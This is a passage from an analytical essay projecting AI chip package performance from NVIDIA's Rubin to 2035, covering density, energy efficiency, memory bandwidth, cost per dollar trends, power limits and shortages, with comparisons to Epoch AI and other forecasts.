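Chip design has more room to improve. NVIDIA says it doubled the throughput per clock cycle of Rubin's Tensor Cores by enlarging one dimension of the grids they process. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per cycle, while a bare multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, that third has about ten times as many transistors as bare multipliers would need. The central estimate assumes that design gains continue at the 12% a year seen since 2017, which gives 2.8× by 2035.

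Energy per operation limits how much of this arithmetic a chip can do without overheating. A Rubin GPU draws up to 2.3 kilowatts. If its memory stacks take 75 watts each and its links about 100 watts in total, the compute dies draw about 1.6 kilowatts, or one watt per square millimetre. At peak speed, that power works out to 0.09 picojoules per 8-bit operation.

Three process steps that each cut power by 30%, TSMC's best case for A14, would increase operations per joule 2.9 times. Three cuts of 20% would double them. The central estimate is a fourfold increase, because better designs also switch fewer transistors per operation. The high estimate, an eightfold increase, is slightly below the GPU trend that Ho and colleagues cite, in which efficiency in 32-bit arithmetic doubles every 2.7 years.

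| Gain from Rubin to 2035 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3× |
| Design | 1.5× | 2.8× | 3× |
| Density and design together | 2× | 5× | 9× |
| Operations per joule | 2× | 4× | 8× |
| Cooling limit (watts per mm²) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Most arithmetic per mm² that cooling allows | 3× | 6× | 8× |
| Arithmetic per mm² in the projection | 2× | 5× | 8× |

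Heat reduces the gain only in the high case, where the 24-die package's total power makes the cooling limit tighter.

### Two workloads on Rubin

The training workload is the step from the roofline examples, training a 100-billion-weight model on Rubin, which takes 2.2 seconds for the 8-bit arithmetic and 0.2 seconds for the memory traffic.

In the generation workload, the same model serves eight users, each with a 128,000-token text. At 8 bits, each user's key-value cache takes 21.5 GB, half the 16-bit figure from Patel and Singh. The eight users share one read of the 100 GB of weights, so each new token accounts for 12.5 GB of weight traffic and 21.5 GB of cache traffic, or 34 GB in all. Rubin's bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s therefore allows about 565 tokens per second, or 71 per user, although its arithmetic units could handle tens of thousands per second in total.

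Under the precision estimates, the 34 GB falls to 28.5 GB in the low case, 16.9 GB in the central case and 10.3 GB in the high case. These gains of 1.2×, 2.0× and 3.3× are slightly smaller than the earlier figures because most of the traffic here is cache, whose precision is harder to reduce than that of the weights.

Epoch AI's inference index offers a rough check on estimating speed from bandwidth. By bandwidth alone, Rubin should generate text 2.4 times as fast as a GB300, and the index puts it at 2.2 times, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The estimate fails for the previous generation, where the index gives the GB300 eight times the capacity of an H200 with less than twice the memory bandwidth. Most of that jump presumably came from linking 72 GPUs instead of eight and from 4-bit arithmetic. A similar change in how packages work together could push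 performance above the projection below.

### The projection

The 2035 packages come from the earlier estimates. For 2028 and 2030, arithmetic per square millimetre grows at a constant rate towards its 2035 value, and memory bandwidth is based on a plausible number of stacks. For example, the central 2030 package has 20 stacks of HBM4E at 16 Gb/s per pin. Each table cell lists compute dies, 8-bit arithmetic and memory bandwidth.

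| Year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 (Rubin) | 2 dies, 17.5 PF, 19 TB/s | same | same |
| 2028 | 2 dies, 20 PF, 25 TB/s | 4 dies, 50 PF, 37 TB/s | 6 dies, 83 PF, 66 TB/s |
| 2030 | 4 dies, 48 PF, 37 TB/s | 6 dies, 107 PF, 82 TB/s | 12 dies, 265 PF, 197 TB/s |
| 2035 | 5 dies, 88 PF, 80 TB/s | 12 dies, 525 PF, 200 TB/s | 24 dies, 1,680 PF, 520 TB/s |

The next table applies the roofline rule and the gains from shorter numbers. Speeds are relative to a Rubin that uses 8 bits for everything, and each cell gives the binding limit. "Arithmetic" means area, density and design together set the speed. In training, the central precision gain of 1.7× applies from 2028 in the central and high cases, because Rubin can already deliver it. In generation, all cases use the low gain in 2028, and the central gain starts in 2030. The high gains apply only in 2035.

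| Workload and case | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, low | 1.2×, arithmetic | 2.7×, arithmetic | 5×, arithmetic |
| Training, central | 4.9×, arithmetic | 10×, arithmetic | 51×, arithmetic |
| Training, high | 8×, arithmetic | 26×, arithmetic | 270×, cooling |
| Generation, low | 1.5×, memory pins | 2.3×, memory pins | 5×, memory pins |
| Generation, central | 2.3×, memory pins | 8.6×, memory pins | 21×, memory pins |
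| Generation, high | 4×, memory pins | 21×, memory pins | 90×, memory power |

A Rubin that trains mostly in NVFP4 already scores 1.7× on this scale, so the training gain from new hardware in the central case is 30×, or 46% a year. In the high case for 2035, memory traffic in a training step would take 7.7 milliseconds and arithmetic 8.4 milliseconds, so memory would soon become the limit there too.

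The low and high rows are extremes, because every input in them errs in the same direction. If the inputs varied independently, their errors would partly cancel. Combining the errors as the square root of the sum of their squares, on a logarithmic scale, narrows the 2035 range to about 13× to 135× for training and 7× to 61× for generation.

The central projection for 2035 is a package with about a third of Rubin's memory bandwidth per operation. A customer who mostly generates text would get nearly the same speed from five compute dies as from twelve. Manufacturers may therefore sell different packages for different work, as NVIDIA planned with Rubin CPX. SemiAnalysis argued at the time that processing prompts on a chip with expensive HBM wastes the memory.

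### Models that span several packages

The training figures assume that little data travels between packages, which isn't true of the 840-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model from the link estimates. Training takes about three times the arithmetic of reading a prompt and, if gradients return by the same routes, twice the traffic. For the earlier batch on 72 Rubins, each GPU would need 13 milliseconds for arithmetic and 17 milliseconds to send data.

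Links already limit the speed of training split this way, and in every case they improve more slowly than arithmetic. Training would therefore speed up only 4×, 10× or 25× by 2035, instead of 5×, 51× or 270×.

Larger packages would help somewhat, because a model would need fewer of them. At 8 bits, the model's weights need three Rubins but would fit in one 1.9 TB package in the central projection for 2035. Training must also store a full-precision copy of each weight and the optimizer state. At 12 bytes per weight, these take 10 TB, or six packages, and with the experts spread across them, about five-sixths of the traffic would still cross the links. An operator can choose a layout that sends less data, but a forecast for the largest models should treat 51× as a ceiling and 10× as the result of a poor layout.

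### Changing one input at a time

Each row starts from the central case of 2035 and changes one thing.

| Change | Training | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51× | 21× |
| 5 compute dies instead of 12 | 21× | 21× |
| 24 compute dies | 102× | 21× |
| Arithmetic per mm² doubles instead of rising fivefold | 20× | 21× |
| Arithmetic per mm² rises eightfold | 61× | 21× |
| Operations per joule double instead of rising fourfold | 31× | 21× |
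| 2,048 pins per stack, stuck at 16 Gb/s | 51× | 10× |
| 64 memory stacks instead of 24 | 51× | 54× |
| Low estimates for shorter numbers | 30× | 12× |
| High estimates for shorter numbers | 84× | 35× |
| Hybrid bonding three years late | 51× | 21× |
| DRAM stacked on the compute dies | 51× | 36–47× |

Package area matters most for training, closely followed by arithmetic per square millimetre. Denser arithmetic helps little unless energy per operation also improves, because cooling limits the eightfold case to sixfold.

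Memory bandwidth matters most for generation. If pins stay at 16 Gb/s and each stack keeps 2,048 of them, generation speed would halve. Doubling the width to 4,096 pins in HBM5 would avoid that loss, since each stack would still reach 8.2 TB/s. A forecaster should therefore watch the width of the HBM5 standard as closely as its pin speed.

A three-year delay to hybrid bonding would affect only how much each stack holds. If manufacturers had to fall back to 16 layers, a central package could hold about 124 of the long texts at once instead of 155. Veedrac estimates that DRAM density roughly doubles each decade, which would more than make up the difference.

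The delay matters only through the last row, since memory on top of the compute die is the main way around the pin limit, and even that may not require hybrid bonding. HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* describes Raptor, an inference chip whose logic die sits on up to four layers of DRAM, with connections 36 micrometres apart. The startup d-Matrix says these connections use 0.37 picojoules per bit. At that rate, moving the central package's 200 TB/s would take about 600 watts, although reading the memory cells would take more. A Raptor card holds only 32 GB, so a large model needs a rack of them, and d-Matrix doesn't seem to have shown a working product yet.

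The high estimate for shorter numbers looks the least likely of the favourable changes, because a heavily trained model loses more quality when its weights are stored in fewer bits. In the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture *Reiner Pope*, the head of the chip startup MatX discusses the possibility that reinforcement learning will lead companies to train models on 100 times more data than the usual rule recommends for their size. Such models would probably need more bits per weight.

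### The projection against the 49% trend

Epoch AI's trend is in bit-operations per second per dollar, while the projection is in operations per second per package, so comparing them takes three steps.

1. Epoch AI puts the average at the end of 2025 at 1.4 × 10¹². Growth of 49% a year multiplies that by 54 in ten years, which gives 7.5 × 10¹³ at the end of 2035.
2. The central package performs 525 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 8 bits gives 4.2 × 10¹⁸ bit-operations per second. Shorter numbers add nothing here, because TPP cancels them.
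3. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the price at which the package would match the trend, about $56,000.

Epoch AI's data imply a price of about $42,000 for a GB300, which has two compute dies. The central package has twelve, and its memory alone would cost $100,000 at Bernstein's forecast HBM price of $53 per gigabyte. The table also includes a case in which the price per compute die stays at the GB300's $21,000 in constant dollars.

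| Case | TPP (10¹⁸ bit-operations per second) | Price that matches the trend | Price at $21,000 per die | Growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | $9,000 | $106,000 | 17% a year |
| Central | 4.2 | $56,000 | $250,000 | 28% a year |
| High | 13 | $180,000 | $510,000 | 34% a year |

All three growth rates fall below 36%, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, because added area multiplies the central package's speed by six but doesn't improve its performance per dollar if each die costs as much as the last.

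Lower profit margins could close some of the gap. At the price Google pays its suppliers, its TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times the TPP per dollar of a GB300. A price cut of that size across the market would raise the central growth rate to 40% a year, but it could happen only once.

Buyers may also gain more than the increase in TPP. Ibarra and colleagues found that a rack of early Rubin samples served DeepSeek R1 at five times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack, the first Blackwell system, although Rubin has only 3.5 times the TPP per GPU. Much of the difference should come from memory, links and software, and memory and links have their own limits.

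### Epoch AI's 2022 forecast

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, projected that GPU progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ single-precision (FP32) operations per second. It fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores explained 95% of the variation in speed.

Epoch AI then added two limits. The first is that transistors stop shrinking somewhere between about 3 nanometres and 0.7 nanometres, which is slightly more than the width of a silicon atom. The second is that designers can keep adding cores by making each one simpler only until a core has too few transistors to work well. The median dates for these limits were 2030 and 2033, respectively.

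The forecast assumed that GPUs would stay roughly the same size. Epoch AI argued that even a tenfold increase in area would raise speed only about threefold, citing a rule that performance grows with the square root of area. That rule describes a single processor core, so it fits poorly when a package gains whole extra dies that work in parallel. Epoch AI considered memory bandwidth as a variable but dropped it because it added little to the fit. The forecast also left out 3D stacking, made no separate allowance for heat, and covered only 32-bit arithmetic outside the Tensor Cores.

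Wccftech lists Rubin at 130 trillion such operations per second, or 65 trillion for each of its two dies, so the package reached the bottom of the predicted range in 2026. Multiplying the per-die figure by the central estimate for density gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ per die in 2035, barely above the bottom of the range. A twelve-die package would reach 1.4 × 10¹⁵, which exceeds the top. The predicted range still looks plausible for a single die, if somewhat high.

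The forecast's bigger problem is that it projects 32-bit speed outside the Tensor Cores, which now matters little for AI. Rubin's 8-bit speed is 135 times as high.

### How much energy efficiency is left

CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. Ho and colleagues estimated how many operations per joule it could ever deliver by adding up two costs, switching transistors and charging the wires between them. (Leakage turned out to be negligible.)

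energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, and reliable switching needs perhaps ten to a hundred times that minimum. Ho and colleagues assumed 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation, as many wires, and supply voltages of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They drew values at random from these ranges many times and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the possible improvement over the H100 could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

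At the 2.7-year doubling time, progress would reach a limit of 207 times the 2022 H100 in about 2043, and a limit of 40 times in about 2037. CMOS energy limits are therefore unlikely to stop progress before 2035, though the later gains may get harder well before then.

Rubin's distance from the energy-efficiency limit depends on the number format. At 16 bits, it performs 1.7 to 2.2 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100, and remains 130- to 170-fold below the limit. At 4 bits, the gap is 240- to 310-fold. The 4-bit gap is larger because Ho and colleagues assumed that energy per operation is proportional to the square of the bit width, while real chips save less energy than that at lower precision.

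The estimate sets no limit on area and counts only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, leaving out memory. This is a fair way to find an upper bound, but it makes the 207-fold figure misleading for text generation. In the generation workload above, reading 34 GB from HBM4 takes about 1.3 joules per token at KAIST's 4.7 picojoules per bit, and multiplying by the weights takes about 0.02 joules. Perfectly efficient arithmetic would save less than 2% of the combined energy.

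Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) considers limits beyond CMOS. Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. If an 8-bit operation erases ten bits, the ceiling is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, over a million times today's level. Forethought calls its note rough, and no known product could approach that figure by 2035. But the estimate does show that a plateau in the 2030s would come from engineering and cost, while chips were still far from the Landauer limit.

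### The case that limits usually give way

In contrast to Epoch AI, Veedrac argued in a 2021 post that claimed limits on transistors greatly understate the remaining room for improvement. Epoch AI cites the post for the view that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold. Veedrac thought area could grow through stacked layers and very large systems, and expected new kinds of memory to replace DRAM if DRAM became the obstacle. The argument was about density and system size, so it didn't depend on using fewer bits per number.

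Four years later, Veedrac gave the post a mixed review. Interconnects had met or exceeded its targets, spending had grown enormously, and DRAM had improved more than expected. But the post had underestimated the SRAM slowdown, and little had been heard about most of the promising new memories. The industry roadmap had delayed a key wire spacing, 8 nanometres, from 2028 to 2033. Veedrac couldn't tell whether the delay reflected a plateau or whether engineers had found easier gains elsewhere, such as moving power wiring to the back of the chip.

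Transistor density also remains far from the 20-fold figure. Rubin has about three times as many transistors per square millimetre as the A100, NVIDIA's flagship in 2021, and the central estimate for 2035 adds another 1.8×. In a comment on the 2021 post, one reader gave a 65% chance of a tenfold gain in operations per joule by 2028, but Veedrac was more pessimistic. According to an estimate Veedrac obtained from the AI model Claude, the gain so far is about 2.9-fold, on course for eightfold.

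Transistor improvements slowed, as the pessimists said, but designers found other ways to raise speed, as Veedrac expected. They used larger packages, wider memory and shorter number formats, each of which has limited room for further gains. This record is a good reason to doubt forecasts that treat any one limit as final, but it doesn't justify assuming that designers will always find a new source of growth in time.

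### Adding packages instead

A limit per package doesn't cap total computing power, because buyers can add packages, and most recent growth has come from doing so. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the total computing power, so better chips contributed a factor of only 1.2. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of 1.3 for more efficient hardware.

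Extra packages work well for generating text because different users' caches can sit on different packages. Eleven Rubins could roughly match the central 2035 package on memory bandwidth, but they would use about 25 kilowatts, compared with 16 to 18 for the 2035 package. Adding packages would serve more users but wouldn't make any one user's text appear faster.

The penalty is larger for arithmetic. Matching the central package takes thirty Rubins drawing 69 kilowatts, four times its power. Data that moved between neighbouring dies at perhaps 10 TB/s would have to cross package-to-package links about a third as fast, and those links alone would use roughly 3 kilowatts, counting both ends.

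Power eventually limits the total as well. The computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would rise 3,800-fold by 2035. If packages were 30 times as fast, that would take about 127 times as many of them. Each would draw seven times as much power as a Rubin, bringing total electricity use to 940 times today's. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Multiplying that share by 940 gives 90% to 280% of current world supply, so the trend can't last until 2035 without far better chips or far more power plants.

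Forethought thinks AI's share of electricity could perhaps rise 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%. Combined with the central package's fourfold gain in operations per joule, that would allow 400 times today's computing power. Growth could therefore slow and still be close to a doubling every year until 2035.

Money may run out first. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including its share of the site's other power use. Epoch AI put the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's 1.1-gigawatt data centre in New Carlisle at $35 billion. At that cost per gigawatt, building data centres that use ten percent of the world's electricity, or roughly 350 gigawatts, would cost about $11 trillion.

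Electricity costs also grow relative to hardware costs. Ho and colleagues calculated that running a $30,000 H100 for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 10% of its price. The central package of 2035 would use about $74,000 of electricity in that time, around 30% of its assumed price.

### Shortages

Buyers in 2026 can't always get the chip packages they want, but this shortage is not a physical limit. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that, if current trends continue, computing power will soon run short, especially for the long texts that AI agents work with. Access to the best models would cost more, and everyday users would shift to smaller ones.

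A shortage raises prices and reduces the number of packages sold, but it doesn't change the speed of each package, and more factories can end it. The scarcity of large substrates and the high price of HBM are problems of this kind. NVIDIA's cut to Rubin's memory bandwidth looks more like a limit, because it lowered the specification of every chip in the rack, however much a customer was willing to pay.

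A shortage of parts can be mistaken for a physical limit. If HBM stays expensive, a designer may put 12 stacks on a package that has room for 20, and the datasheet will look as if the chip had run out of pins. The price per gigabyte and the number of unused memory sites help distinguish the two cases.

New capacity, such as Samsung's hybrid-bonding line, takes roughly three years to reach full production. Today's shortages could therefore lower the projection's 2028 figures, but they are of little use in forecasting 2035.
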